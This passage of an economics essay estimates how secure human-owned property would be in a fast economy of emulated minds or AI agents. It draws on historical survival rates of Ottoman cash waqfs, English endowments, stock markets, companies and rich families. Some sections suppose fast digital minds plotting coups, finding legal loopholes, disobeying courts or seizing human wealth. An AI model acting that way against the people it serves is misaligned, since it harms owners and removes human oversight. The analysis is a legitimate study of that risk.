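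*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds an even sharper contrast. With growth of 30% a year, a planner acting for all humanity would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction if satisfaction had no ceiling, but only about 0.3% if it had one. With a ceiling, raising growth from 5% a year to 40% only raises the acceptable risk from 0.1% to 0.3%. Owners could reasonably accept a higher risk of losing their property, since they may still be alive afterward and may find charity. But anyone who feels as the retired woman does will care little whether the gain is a hundredfold or 4,096-fold.

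Caplan thinks the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month. Fast minds could still be dangerous in a slowly growing economy, and owners would then bear the risk without the gains from fast growth. If savings doubled only once in the year, a 40% chance of losing them would leave expected wealth only 20% higher. At today's growth rate, expected wealth would fall by more than a third.

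For an individual owner, the two measures often lead to the same decision. Once the fast economy exists, keeping her money out of it doesn't protect her from ems who can seize everything, so she may as well invest. The measures conflict when a government or electorate decides whether to let such an economy develop, because allowing it brings both the growth and the danger.

It also matters whether owners would lose their property separately or all at once. If 40% of them, picked at random, lost everything each year, the rest could insure them for a tiny fraction of their gains. If they instead had a 40% chance each year of all losing everything together, each owner would face the same risk, but a loss would leave no human owner able to pay claims. Growiec and Prettner similarly point out that humanity can survive people dying one at a time because people have children. Caplan's 0.5% is a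 chance that humanity loses its property in a single event, so insurance among humans would not help.

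## Whether risks to property follow subjective time, growth or the calendar

Some risks to property would follow the calendar however fast minds became. Floods and the deaths of human owners, for example, would come no sooner if the minds in a data centre thought a thousand times faster. Risks that arise from minds making plans, talking to each other and changing their opinions probably would come sooner.

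*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that if wars, revolutions and expropriations keep happening at their historical intervals, but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifespan, so people would need an extremely stable peace to be secure. Hanson seems to accept that these events would come at this faster rate. He names wars and revolutions as probably the main long-run risk to humans, and says that ems might fit a few millennia of history into a few calendar years. Yet he also expects the ems' world to seem more stable than ours. Both views can be right if different dangers follow different measures of time.

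### What drives each danger

A coup begins with talk, as the plotters find each other, test one another's loyalty and agree on a plan. If that takes humans a month, ems running at 1,000 times human speed (k = 1,000) could do it in 43 minutes. Revolutions also spread by talk. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) dates the fall of more than 1,900 political regimes, most of them to the day. In 1848 a revolution broke out in Paris in late February, and several other European regimes fell in March.

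Seizing a palace still takes soldiers, who move at the usual pace, but seizing computers may not. Bostrom and Shulman add that conquering digital minds could be more profitable than conquering humans, because a conqueror who hacks or replaces digital minds can keep the hardware and its output, whereas massacring a human population destroys the country's production. Fast minds may therefore be tempted by conquest more often than human history suggests.

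Old agreements also weaken as the people who made them leave. An em who promised to look after a human client's savings would finish a century-long career in about five weeks, and the em's successor would know of the promise only from a file. AI agents may differ. If a developer leaves a model unchanged for a year, it may treat the promise the same way on the last day as on the first, however much it has thought in between. The risk would then come from new versions, so it would depend more on how many are released in a calendar year than on k.

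Economic growth causes other losses. Shares in a canal company lose their value when railways arrive, however fast the canal's managers think. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes growth as a ladder of innovation, in which the economy doubles once abilities have doubled on average across its sectors. Growth in the number of minds could also strain a basic income. Bostrom and Shulman expect that a universal safety net would soon need limits on copying, because new claimants could appear as fast as someone could buy the hardware.

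Earthquakes and solar storms follow the calendar, as do human deaths, human elections and anything that has to wait for a human signature.

### A formula for the three kinds of risk

A simple model adds the three together:

risk per calendar year = a + b·k + c·d,

where d is the number of economic doublings in a calendar year, a is the risk per calendar year from dangers that ignore both speed and growth, b is the risk per subjective year, and c is the risk per doubling. When the total is small, it is close to the chance of loss within the year. When it is large, the chance of loss is 1 − e^(−total), which never exceeds 100%.

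Today, people think at normal speed (k = 1) and the economy doubles about every 15 years (d ≈ 1/15). In Hanson's economy, minds think 1,000 times as fast (k = 1,000) and the economy doubles every month (d = 12). Risks that follow subjective time therefore become 1,000 times as frequent per calendar year. Risks that follow growth become about 180 times as frequent, because today's economy would take about 180 years to double twelve times. Risks that follow the calendar stay as frequent as they are now.

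The table shows what happens to Caplan's risk, which works out to 0.02% a year, and to a risk of 1% a year, if each comes entirely from a single source.

| What the risk follows | Multiplied by | Chance of loss per calendar year, if 0.02% today | Chance of loss per calendar year, if 1% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar | 1 | 0.02% | 1% |
| Economic doublings | 180 | 3.5% | 83% |
| Subjective time | 1,000 | 18% | over 99.9% |

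If the whole risk followed growth instead of subjective time, owners would still face a yearly risk of 3.5%. That would ruin about two-thirds of them over a thirty-year retirement, if the fast economy lasted that long. Even if only a tenth of Caplan's 0.02% yearly risk followed subjective time, that tenth alone would grow to 2% a year, a hundred times today's total.

The growth figure may be too high, though. Hanson thinks that about half of em growth could come just from making more ems. The innovation that now comes with one doubling of the economy would then take two, and a calendar year would bring about 90 years' worth of new technology at today's pace instead of 180. Caplan, who doesn't expect even one doubling a year, would put the figure much lower. He argues on Econlib that faster growth has to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". If he is right, growth-driven risks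 rise less than fifteenfold, while the b·k term doesn't change.

### In what sense the ems' world is stable

Hanson expects stability because monthly growth "looks slow to typical high-speed ems", as he writes in the book's *Introduction*. They would experience only one doubling of the economy in 83 subjective years, so they would hardly need to retrain during a century-long career, unlike human typesetters and travel agents.

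This stability applies to jobs and technology. In the Overcoming Bias post, Hanson argues that ten doublings would span at least ten subjective centuries, "plenty of time for lots of cultural and social change". He was defending the em era against readers who thought it too short to be worth studying, but the point also supports Caplan. An em's training could stay useful for her whole life while the political beliefs around her changed beyond recognition.

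Slow growth could even make politics less stable. An economy that doubles every 83 subjective years grows about 0.8% per subjective year. If much of that growth comes from copying ems, income per em may hardly grow, and Hanson expects wages near subsistence. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes break down more often when income per head is low and when it is growing slowly or shrinking. One possible reason they discuss is that a crisis gives people grievances and leaves the government less money to buy support. If the em economy stalled for one calendar month, ems would live through 83 years of stagnation, though they might be less aggrieved than poor humans because their virtual surroundings would be comfortable and they would never go hungry.

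### What history can and cannot separate

History offers a partial test of the formula, because growth has varied widely while human minds have kept the same speed. If political upheaval kept pace with doublings of the economy, it should have become more common as world growth sped up after 1789. Djuve and colleagues found waves instead of a steady rise. About 20% of regimes fell in 1848, and nearly as many in the years just after each world war. Between 1880 and the First World War the figure was 1% to 5% a year, and it has been fairly low again since 1995. Together with their finding on growth, this suggests that c is close to zero, or even negative, for political dangers.

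Few of these breakdowns cost owners their property. Djuve and colleagues count extending the vote from men to all adults as a change of regime, so their rates don't measure the size of the risk to property, though they are useful for seeing how upheaval varies with growth.

If political risk doesn't follow growth, it must belong to a (calendar time) or b (subjective time). We can't use history to tell which, because a century has always been both a hundred calendar years and a hundred years of human experience. Messages have sped up enormously since 1848 without making regimes fall more often, which is weak evidence that faster communication alone doesn't speed up political change. But the people reading those messages still thought at human speed, so this doesn't show what faster thinking would do. The case for a large b therefore has to rest on how coups and changes of belief work. That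 case seems fairly good, because both depend on minds plotting and persuading, and neither obviously requires a calendar year to pass.

### Risk that changes with age

The formula so far gives an arrangement the same risk in its first year as in its hundredth. Real arrangements may become safer with age for two different reasons.

One reason average risk can fall over time is that the most fragile arrangements fail first. Suppose 1,000 trusts manage property for human owners. Half are badly designed and face a 2% risk of failure per subjective year, while the other half face 0.02%. After a hundred subjective years, or about five calendar weeks, roughly 68 of the bad trusts and 490 of the good ones are left. The average risk has fallen from about 1% to 0.26% per subjective year, though no trust has become any safer. Ord calls this winnowing. It doesn't help the owners whose trusts failed,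 and it requires many separate arrangements, so it can't occur if all human property depends on one settlement with the ems.

A rule can also become entrenched as people come to rely on it. Lenders accept property as security because courts protect it, insurers price policies on the same assumption, and each new contract adds somebody who would lose if the protection ended. Fast minds would write those contracts quickly, so a rule could become entrenched within a few calendar weeks.

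Outside observers can't easily tell whether an arrangement has lasted because it is strong or because it has been lucky. *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (Svolik 2008) addresses this problem in democracies by separating those that survive because they are consolidated from those that survive because circumstances favour them. A property settlement that lasted through a year of monthly doublings might have survived for either reason.

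A thing's age depends on how time is measured. The Lindy effect is the tendency of old things to last longer. In one simple version, something that has reached age t₀ has a chance of t₀/t of reaching age t, so it has even odds of doubling its age. A rule protecting shareholders that is a hundred years old when the em era begins will have existed for nearly seven doublings of the economy at today's rate. Its chance of lasting one more calendar year is 99% if age counts in calendar years, 36% if it counts in doublings of the economy, and 9% if it counts in subjective years. In the subjective case, the first calendar year is by far the riskiest. A rule that survived it would have a 52% chance of surviving the second year, and one that reached the tenth would have a 90% chance of surviving that year.

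Risk can also rise with age. On Econlib, Caplan lists what ems who had grown apart from humans might come to resent: humans would hold most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy, though the ems would vastly outnumber them. The meaning of an old contract may also drift until the managers who carry it out no longer understand what its authors wanted.

The reassurance that Ord finds in long survival remains if risk grows as a power of age, but it disappears if risk grows exponentially, which may be why a ninety-year-old man can't expect another ninety years. Resentment could grow exponentially if each resentful em won over others. If the risk started at Caplan's 0.02% per subjective year and doubled every subjective century, the chance of loss would reach 50% in about five and a half calendar months, instead of three and a half years at a constant risk.

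### Fast traders under slow courts

Traders at k = 1,000 might buy and sell shares under the authority of a human court, which alone can change who counts as an owner. If the court hears ten important property cases a year, and each has a 0.01% chance of ending in a ruling that voids human titles, the risk from such rulings is 0.1% a year. That risk stays the same if the traders speed up to k = 10,000.

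Stock exchanges already have a somewhat similar speed gap. Programs trade in far less than a thousandth of a second and disputes take months or years, yet shareholders' titles have not become thousands of times less secure. But trading programs have no political aims, while minds that could reason about the law would spend the thousand subjective years between annual reviews looking for gaps in it. If they found one serious loophole per subjective century, they would have ten to use before the court closed any.

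The court's slowness also protects owners only while the traders obey the court. The traders could reconsider whether to obey in every subjective generation, and during a single long case they might build private tribunals that they preferred. A slow court therefore makes the risk of legal change follow the calendar, but the risks of loopholes and disobedience still follow subjective time.

### A fast city sealed off from people

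Suppose one of Hanson's em cities were sealed except for a gate that opened one day each year. Human farms and houses outside would be safe from any upheaval within, because the rebels could not reach them. For that property, b would be zero, however fast the city ran.

Human shares in the city's companies would be fully exposed. The seal would also remove both of Hanson's reasons for hope, since the ems would share no working institutions with humans and have no human friends.

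But the owners would care only about who was in power when the gate opened. Caplan's calculation treats every loss as final, whereas a later government might restore what an earlier one took. Say there is a 0.02% chance per subjective year that a government honouring human claims gives way to one that doesn't, and a 0.1% chance per subjective year of a change back. The probability that the owners' claims are void on the first opening day would then be 12% instead of 18%. In later years it would level off at about 17% instead of climbing towards certainty. This requires both the ownership records and the assets to survive. If the humans' wealth had already been spent, a later government could restore their titles but might be unable to return the money.

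### A society of mixed speeds

Using a single value of k simplifies even Hanson's own scenario. According to the *Introduction*, ems could run at anything from a million times slower than humans to a million times faster, grouped into speed classes with different cultures. An em at the top of that range would live a thousand subjective years in under nine hours, about the length of one working day to a retired em at human speed.

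For plots to seize property, the relevant speed is that of the fastest group that could succeed without help from the others. A few rulers at k = 1,000,000 could matter more than trillions of workers at k = 1,000 if the rulers controlled the computers on which everyone else ran. If the rulers needed the workers' cooperation, they would have to wait for the workers to decide.

How soon ems forget their settlement with humans could instead depend on the slowest ems. An em who helped negotiate it and then retired to human speed would remember it a year later as last year's work, while employed ems would have gone through forty generations of 25 years. Retirees would have reason to keep the settlement from being forgotten, because their own savings would be at risk. Their influence is less certain, since Hanson suggests that votes might be weighted by speed. A thousand retirees at human speed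 would then have as much voting power as one typical worker.

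## How long trusts and endowments have lasted

At k = 1,000, a living human owner would be rather like a dead founder to her fund managers. As they experience time, her instructions would be centuries old, and a manager might hear from her once in a career. Endowments are therefore a useful guide to how her property might fare. In an endowment, somebody gives land or money to support a school, a church or the poor, and later generations who never met the founder have to look after it and spend the income as the founder wished.

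### The cash endowments of Bursa

Under Islamic law an endowment, or waqf, has to be perpetual. Jurists therefore preferred land and buildings, but by the early fifteenth century Ottoman courts were also approving endowments of money. The trustee of a cash waqf lent out its capital, usually for a year at a time, and spent the interest on a good cause such as a teacher's wages. In 1676, for example, Mehmed Ali of Bursa gave 50 grus (silver coins) to pay for a yearly banquet for the poor. He then demanded his money back, the trustee refused, and a judge declared the waqf irrevocable. Founders staged such disputes to get a ruling that stopped them and their heirs from revoking the endowment later.

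Critics in the sixteenth century expected endowments of money, known as cash waqfs, to collapse fairly soon. Cizakca (2010), in *Ottoman Cash Waqfs Revisited*, checked this prediction against Bursa's registers, sampling them about every twenty years between 1555 and 1823. Cizakca matched the 2,688 sampled entries by district and identified 761 separate waqfs. Of these, 148 (19%) lasted more than a century.

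The true share could be higher or lower. Clerks often left out the district, so Cizakca could not trace every waqf and regards 19% as a minimum. A waqf that first appeared after 1723 also could not reach 100 years before the registers end. But the 761 waqfs are ones that appear repeatedly, and a waqf that failed within a few years might appear only once. If each of the 761 accounts for at least two entries, up to 1,166 entries are left over. If each of those was a separate, short-lived waqf, the share that lasted a century falls to 8%.

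### Fixed rates, trustees and tenants

Cizakca thinks the long-lived waqfs survived because they gained new capital. In 1785 a waqf that helped one Bursa neighbourhood pay its taxes earned 257.5 grus, spent 86.5 and saved the rest, and three other waqfs added small sums to its capital. Of 36 century-old waqfs that Cizakca examined, 29 had increased their capital in similar ways. However, the sample contains no short-lived waqfs for comparison, and the additions may be partly a result of long life, since a waqf that lasts longer has more chances to receive a gift.

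Founders usually fixed the interest rate permanently. Between 1667 and 1805, all but four of 1,563 waqfs earned between 9% and 12%, while lenders in Istanbul were charging 18% to 25% in the late seventeenth century. Borrowers could make a large profit by taking money from a Bursa waqf and lending it in Istanbul, and the trustees were best placed to do this. In 1767 Halil Efendi, a professional trustee, borrowed 14 grus from waqfs he managed. In 1785 his successor borrowed 79 grus from four of the six waqfs he managed. Cizakca infers that such trustees re-lent the money at market rates. Founders had capped the rate for moral and religious reasons, but the cap seems to have moved income from the endowments to their managers.

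Courts caught some abuses. A court in Cyprus accused a trustee of fraud for lending to the poor at 20% or 30% when the donor had allowed only 10%. But a trustee who borrowed at the permitted rate was harder to fault.

Waqfs that owned buildings could lose them to their tenants. After fires destroyed much of Istanbul's endowed property, a law of 1611–12 let trustees raise money for rebuilding by granting long leases, some for as much as ninety years. The tenant paid a lump sum roughly equal to the value of the property, then a small yearly rent. Later rules let tenants sell their leases and leave them to their children. The waqf still held the title for most of this time, but the Turkish Republic eventually let tenants buy full ownership.

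The economist Trammell uses a similar arrangement to illustrate how patient investors can gain influence over the future. In a podcast interview on patient philanthropy by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), he explains that a hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land outright. An investor who buys land and sells such a lease therefore pays only about 10% of the price, on balance, to own the land after the first century. That is cheap only if whoever holds the land when the lease ends gives it back. The Ottoman endowments had kept the same kind of claim, and some of their tenants never returned the land.

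### Seizures

The Bursa count stops in 1823, just before the largest loss. By then waqfs controlled much of the empire's land, and the state needed money. Sultan Mahmud II put practically all endowments under a government ministry, which sent their income to the Treasury. The Treasury at first paid out what the endowments needed, but later called the payments "aid" and cut them to a quarter. An 1863 directive extended the system to cash waqfs, and in 1954 the Turkish Republic pooled what was left of their capital to create a bank. Cizakca blames state policy more than anything else for their end. The 19% therefore mostly measures how many waqfs survived ordinary decay before the state took them over.

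English endowments had met a similar fate three centuries earlier. Henry VIII's government closed every monastery in England between 1536 and 1540, including some that had held their land for more than four hundred years. The Crown then turned to the chantries, endowments that paid priests to say masses for their founders' souls. *The Impact of the Reformation on the Building and Repair of Churches* describes the Chantries Act of 1547 as a final step in this process. Edward III had founded St Stephen's College in the palace of Westminster, one of the grandest endowments lost, in 1348, and Edward VI dissolved it exactly 200 years later (Biggs 2016, *The College and Canons of St Stephen's, Westminster*).

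In November 1789, France's National Assembly, facing bankruptcy, nationalized the property of the Catholic Church, and the state began to sell it.

Each of these governments wanted money, and in England and France a change in belief had also weakened the owners' claim to their property. Protestants who thought that masses did nothing for the dead could see chantry land as wasted. Once beliefs had changed, a monastery's age gave it little protection. An observer in 1530 who applied the Lindy effect, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue, would have rated England's oldest monasteries the safest, but all of them were gone within ten years.

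Mass seizures also make it hard to turn a count of failures into a yearly risk. *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, an online comment, quotes an example from Trammell. Suppose a region has a 0.5% risk each year of a conquest that wipes out every endowment in it. A waqf worth a billion dollars would then have a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the founder had instead divided the money into a billion waqfs of one dollar each, a conquest would destroy them all at once. A historian who counted a billion failures might conclude that a waqf has less than one chance in a billion of lasting that long, when the true figure is still 0.7%.

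Counting survivors can mislead in the same way. Bursa's 761 waqfs existed under one state, so as evidence about the risk of seizure they are closer to one observation than to 761.

For the same reason, spreading property among several trusts protects against some dangers but not others. If ten trusts each have a 20% chance of lasting a century and fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 89%. If one government can seize all ten on the same day, that chance may be no better than 20%.

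### The survivors

Several Oxford and Cambridge colleges have held endowments since the Middle Ages, partly because Parliament exempted them from the Chantries Act. The Act also exempted St George's College at Windsor, which has lasted nearly seven centuries. Edward III founded it in the same year as St Stephen's, which lasted only two centuries because it had no exemption.

Some colleges have also kept their property while moving away from their original purpose. The founders of All Souls in Oxford wanted its fellows to pray for the dead, especially those killed in the wars with France, but it is now a wealthy research institution. Its endowment has survived, though a founder who cared mainly about the prayers might disagree. Similarly, a human owner who depends on a fund gains nothing from its survival if the managers run it for somebody else.

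Benjamin Franklin's bequests lasted as long as he intended. According to Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020), a summary of research for donors, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to grow for two centuries. By 1990 Boston had $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million. A difference in growth of 0.4 percentage points a year, after payouts, is enough to produce that gap over 200 years. Both cities ended up with far less than steady growth of 5% a year would have produced. Wiblin and colleagues calculate that $1,000 growing at that rate becomes $17 million after 200 years, and Franklin's £1,000 was worth several thousand dollars.

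These examples suffer from survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by its surviving members. In 2011 the BBC reported that ScotsCare, a London charity, was celebrating its 400th year. A charity founded in 1611 that closed in 1620 would get no such report. If 1,000 founders set up endowments in one year and 20 of the endowments are still running five centuries later, someone who looks only at those 20 will see no failures, even though the chance of lasting that long was 2%.

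A fair estimate of how long endowments last has to count all those founded, including the ones that failed. *Decline of the Ottoman Cash Waqfs* makes this point about the sultans' great land endowments, some of which still operate. Their fame does not show that land was safer than cash, because nobody had calculated the average survival rate of land endowments, most of which had much humbler founders.

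### How the law limits founders

Even if nobody seizes a founder's property, the founder can't control it indefinitely. English judges developed the rule against perpetuities in the seventeenth century to limit how long the dead could control land. In its traditional form, the rule voids a gift to a future owner unless the gift is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. Under this rule, a woman can leave a house in trust for her children and then for those of her grandchildren who reach 21, but not for whichever descendant is alive in 2300.

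Several US states have dropped or weakened the rule, partly to attract the business of managing long trusts. South Dakota abolished it in 1983, and Wyoming lets many trusts run for 1,000 years. The law counts calendar years, so trustees at k = 1,000 would experience the traditional 21 years after a death as 21,000 subjective years. Courts would also have to decide whether an em can count as the person whose death starts the 21 years. If it can, a retired em running extremely slowly might keep a trust going almost forever.

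The law generally allows charitable trusts to last forever, but courts can change their purposes. Under the doctrine of cy-près (Norman French for "as near as possible"), a court that finds a charity's purpose impossible or impracticable can redirect its money to a similar purpose. Francis Jackson of Boston left money to campaign against slavery, but the United States abolished slavery before the courts had settled his estate. In 1867 a Massachusetts court redirected the money to helping freed slaves.

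Few people would object to that decision. But the doctrine lets later judges decide what "impracticable" means, and fast judges would see purposes become obsolete sooner in calendar time. A purpose that takes 150 subjective years to become obsolete would last about eight calendar weeks at k = 1,000.

US law also affects how fast a foundation uses up its capital. According to an article from the MacArthur Foundation, foundations did not have to pay out anything before 1969. Congress then set a yearly minimum of 6% of assets, which fell to 5% in 1976. At 5%, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations longevity should be valued*, a foundation's capital is about as likely to outgrow inflation as to fall behind it. An endowment can therefore shrink even if nobody is at fault, and one that loses 1% a year after inflation has only 37% of its value left after a century.

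In a fast economy, it would be important to specify whether the payout rule uses calendar years or subjective years. Hanson's economy grows by about 0.8% per subjective year at k = 1,000. A fund that earned that rate but paid out 5% per subjective year would lose half its value in about six calendar days.

### Drift after the founder's death

Drift is harder to measure than seizure, because people disagree about what a founder would have wanted. Henry Ford and his son Edsel set up the Ford Foundation in 1936. *The Betrayal of Founders*, from the free-market Adam Smith Institute, presents it as a case of drift, arguing that Henry Ford distrusted professional charity and the foundation grew into a huge example of it. According to the Chronicle's article, old foundations are probably not worse in general, though no research settles the matter.

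*The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, a law review essay, finds from American tax returns that foundations' administrative spending, relative to what they give away, rises by about 12% as soon as the last living donor dies. The timing suggests that managers are more careful while a donor is around to notice, though higher overheads don't prove that a foundation has abandoned its purpose.

Some donors have decided that their foundations shouldn't last forever. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?* describes Heather Higgins's argument that most legal ways of enforcing a donor's wishes fail, so founders should close their foundations after a set number of years. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune from the retailer Sears, designed his to close after his death. Human owners could not copy him so easily, because they need an income for the rest of their lives, and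 in thirty calendar years managers at k = 1,000 would have about 30,000 subjective years to drift from the owners' wishes.

### Estimates of the yearly risk

In his work on long-term philanthropy, Trammell estimated the combined risk of seizure and drift at 0.5% a year for institutions that explicitly aimed to last and had fairly well-defined values. He based this on what he called a cursory look at foundations and other institutions of the past thousand years. Cash waqfs fit that description, since the law required them to be perpetual, but Bursa's record implies a risk about three times as high. Survivorship bias may explain some of the difference, because the institutions that come to mind from the past thousand years are mostly those that had a lasting effect.

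In *The case for investing to give later*, Hoeijmakers (2020) estimates the risk of losing the money separately from the risk of drift. His lowest figure for loss, 0.1% a year, comes from estimates of global catastrophe risk, and his highest, 4%, is the rate at which American non-profits close. He thinks the true figure is much closer to 0.1%, since non-profits also close for reasons such as failing to raise funds, which would not affect an investor who already has the money. For drift, his best guess is 2% a year, even for a committed donor who sets up a suitable legal structure. He stresses that he spent hardly any time on most of these figures.

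Founders Pledge, where Hoeijmakers worked, was more confident that good design could mostly prevent both problems. It suggested, for instance, a fund legally separate from its parent organisation and bound to give its money to charity. Founders Pledge later started a fund with $1 million. According to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the fund began as a trust inside Founders Pledge's UK entity, which hoped to make it a separate charity eventually. The earlier report's calculations also covered only ten years, which is less than four calendar days at k = 1,000.

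The writer who quoted Trammell's example of the billion waqfs doubts that there is a "silver bullet" design that would make a fund last for centuries. Trammell is unsure whether being large helps or hurts a fund's chances of lasting. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a large fund may attract people who want to seize it, but it can also afford more lawyers, and its trustees could split it up.

He adds that uncertainty about the risk is a reason for philanthropists to invest. If the risk might be very high or close to zero, the few funds that survive for centuries could do enough good to make up for the many that fail. That reasoning suits a donor who wants to do the most good on average, but it is much less useful to a retired person whose only fund may fail.

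### From survival shares to half-lives

If a share S of a founding group survives for T years, and the risk is the same every year, then

hazard rate = −ln(S) / T, and half-life = T × ln(2) / −ln(S).

Rounding Bursa's figure to a fifth gives S = 0.2 and T = 100. The hazard rate is then 1.6% a year and the half-life is 43 years. If all of that risk followed subjective time, half of such endowments would be gone after 16 calendar days at k = 1,000. The table applies the same conversion to the other estimates.

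| Basis of the estimate | Risk per year | Share lasting a century | Half-life in ordinary years | Calendar half-life at k = 1,000, if all risk follows subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of assets, lowest figure | 0.1% | 90% | 693 years | 8 months |
| Seizure and drift, Trammell's estimate | 0.5% | 61% | 138 years | 7 weeks |
| Bursa's cash waqfs | 1.6% | 20% | 43 years | 16 days |
| Drift alone, best guess | 2% | 13% | 34 years | 13 days |
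| Closure of American non-profits | 4% | 2% | 17 years | 6 days |

These half-lives are all shorter than the 1,000 subjective years needed for an even chance of lasting one calendar year. At Bursa's rate, the chance is one in ten million.

These figures would change if the most fragile arrangements failed first. Suppose half of Bursa's waqfs had a 5% yearly risk of failing and the other half had a 1% risk. About 19% would still last a century, but half would be gone after 28 years instead of 43. Nearly all the waqfs that reached a hundred would come from the sturdier half, and about half of those would last another 69 years. An owner who knew in advance which kind she had would be much better off, though 69 subjective years is only 25 calendar days.

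The larger uncertainty is how much of the risk would scale with subjective time. The risk of fire would not, but the risks of profiteering by trustees and seizure by a government of fast minds probably would. Bursa's registers don't separate losses by cause. If only a tenth of the 1.6% annual risk scaled with subjective time, the half-life at k = 1,000 would be about five calendar months, and only a fifth of the endowments would be left after one calendar year instead of after a century.

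## How long fortunes, securities and legal orders have lasted

Few people own an endowment. Rentiers in a fast economy would more likely live on shares, bonds or a pension fund, and would need a state to enforce their claims. The usual figures for such assets are encouraging. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, calculate that a dollar put into American shares in 1900 had grown to $124,854 by the end of 2025. After inflation, the investment grew 3,296-fold, or 6.6% a year, while bonds returned 1.6% a year. Shares did better than bonds in all 21 countries whose markets have continuous records since 1900.

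These figures have the same survivorship bias as famous old endowments. The United States had an unusually successful century, and a market that a revolution closed for decades has no continuous record.

### Stock markets that ended

Jorion and Goetzmann (1999) collected share-price indexes for 39 countries in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*. Between 1921 and 1996, American prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the fastest of any country. The median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over 75 years, $1,000 would have become about $23,500 at the American rate and $1,800 at the median rate. The indexes leave out dividends, so owners earned more than these figures show.

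An investor in 1914 could not have known from past returns which markets to avoid. Taylor (2018), in *The Russian Stock Market Before the Revolution*, found that Russian and American shares had returned about the same since 1864. By 1918 the Bolsheviks had taken over Russia's large companies. Communist governments later did the same in Eastern Europe and China. They paid investors no compensation, according to Global Financial Data's *Four Centuries of Financial Markets*, and some investors lost everything.

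If we add Russia and China to the 21 countries with continuous records, two of 23 markets lost everything in 126 years, which implies a risk of about 0.07% a year and a half-life of 960 years. Adding five Eastern European markets, such as Budapest and Warsaw, would triple the risk to 0.23% and cut the half-life to about 300 years. Both estimates are rough, partly because all the losses came from one political movement, and we can't infer much from them about how often such movements arise.

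An investor with shares all over the world in 1917 lost only the Russian ones. Spreading money across types of asset has also helped. Dimson and colleagues report that since 1900, shares and bonds have several times lost more than 70% of their real value, but a mixture of 60% shares and 40% bonds has never lost more than half. Human owners might find it harder to spread their risks in Hanson's scenario, where most of the economy is in a few dense em cities that might all be affected by the same political events.

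### Companies that disappear without failing

Companies disappear much faster than markets. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales, which gave public companies a half-life of about ten years, with estimates from seven to twelve depending on the method. Old companies were about as likely to disappear in a given year as young ones.

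A company can disappear without its shareholders losing their investment. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the disappearances, and in a merger the shareholders normally receive cash or shares in the buyer. Only 8% of the companies went bankrupt or into liquidation. If those were the only failures, the half-life of a company would be about 125 years. But another 43% left the stock market or disappeared for unspecified reasons, and if all of them had failed too, the half-life would be 20 years.

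Daepp and colleagues point out that a constant risk of about 10% a year can't explain the oldest companies. At that rate, even if the world had 100 million companies, only about 4,500 would reach 100 years and none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe are centuries old. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company founded in 578, lasted until it went into liquidation in 2006. A few companies probably face a much lower risk than the rest, as the sturdier half of Bursa's endowments may have done.

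Shareholders also have to keep up with changes in the economy. About 80% of the value of American listed companies in 1900 was in industries that are now small or extinct. Railways made up 63% of the market then and make up less than 1% now, yet railway shares have still done better than the American market as a whole. A declining industry can pay its owners well while new companies issue shares and take over more of the market, but the owners still have to decide what to do with the money they receive.

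If companies have a half-life of ten years, an investor with shares in 100 of them would have to replace about seven a year. She would have to replace 19 a day if company deaths followed subjective time at k = 1,000, or three a day if they followed the doublings of Hanson's economy. A human could not do this herself, so she would depend on whoever reinvested her money, even if none of her companies failed.

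### Families that kept their rank

Some families seem to have stayed rich for far longer than companies last. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) compares a 1427 tax census of Florence with the city's tax records for 2011. The researchers had no family trees, so they treated people in 2011 as probable descendants of those with the same surname in 1427. Descendants of families at the 90th percentile of wealth in 1427 had about 12% more real wealth than descendants of those at the 10th percentile. The equivalent difference in earnings was 5%. When the researchers shuffled the surnames at random a million times, fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one.

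A 12% difference after six centuries is strong evidence that social position changes slowly, but it would be a very poor return on a fortune. The figure also covers only the families that stayed. Of the roughly 1,900 surnames in the census, around 800 matched names in the 2011 data, and privacy rules hid about 400 more because only a few taxpayers shared them. The remaining 700 had no match because the families had died out, moved away or changed their names.

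England's richest families in the mid-1800s were still well above average in wealth five generations later, but they had lost most of their advantage. Clark and Cummins, in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858-2012*, followed 634 rare surnames through records of what people owned when they died. From 1858 to 1887, people with the richest group of surnames typically left nearly 190 times as much as the average person. Between 1999 and 2011, people with the same surnames left 3.6 times as much, a 98% fall in their advantage. About 39% of people in this group who died after 1993 left too little to need probate, the legal process for settling larger estates.

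Neither study follows any particular asset. A family could lose every field and share it once owned and still keep its rank if its children earned new money. Clark and Cummins find evidence that this happened often. If one generation with a given surname was ten times as rich as average, the next was typically about five times as rich. This pace of decline hardly changed as the top rate of inheritance tax rose from about 4% for the earliest generation to an average of 69% for people who died between 1960 and 1993. If wealth had passed down mainly through bequests, the higher tax should have brought rich families closer to the average much sooner.

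Families may pass on an underlying social status that changes slowly, while luck makes each member's wealth vary around it. Data from Florence fit this explanation. Some surnames were common among the city's lawyers, bankers, doctors or goldsmiths in 1427, and people with those surnames were more likely to work in the same occupation nearly six centuries later.

Human rentiers in a fast economy would be unable to recover from losing their property by taking skilled jobs. If a Victorian heir gambled away the family's shares, a daughter might restore the family's position by becoming a surgeon. If employers no longer wanted human surgeons, the family would stay poor. The persistence of family rank is therefore weak evidence that people could live on property alone for generations.

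### The lives of constitutions

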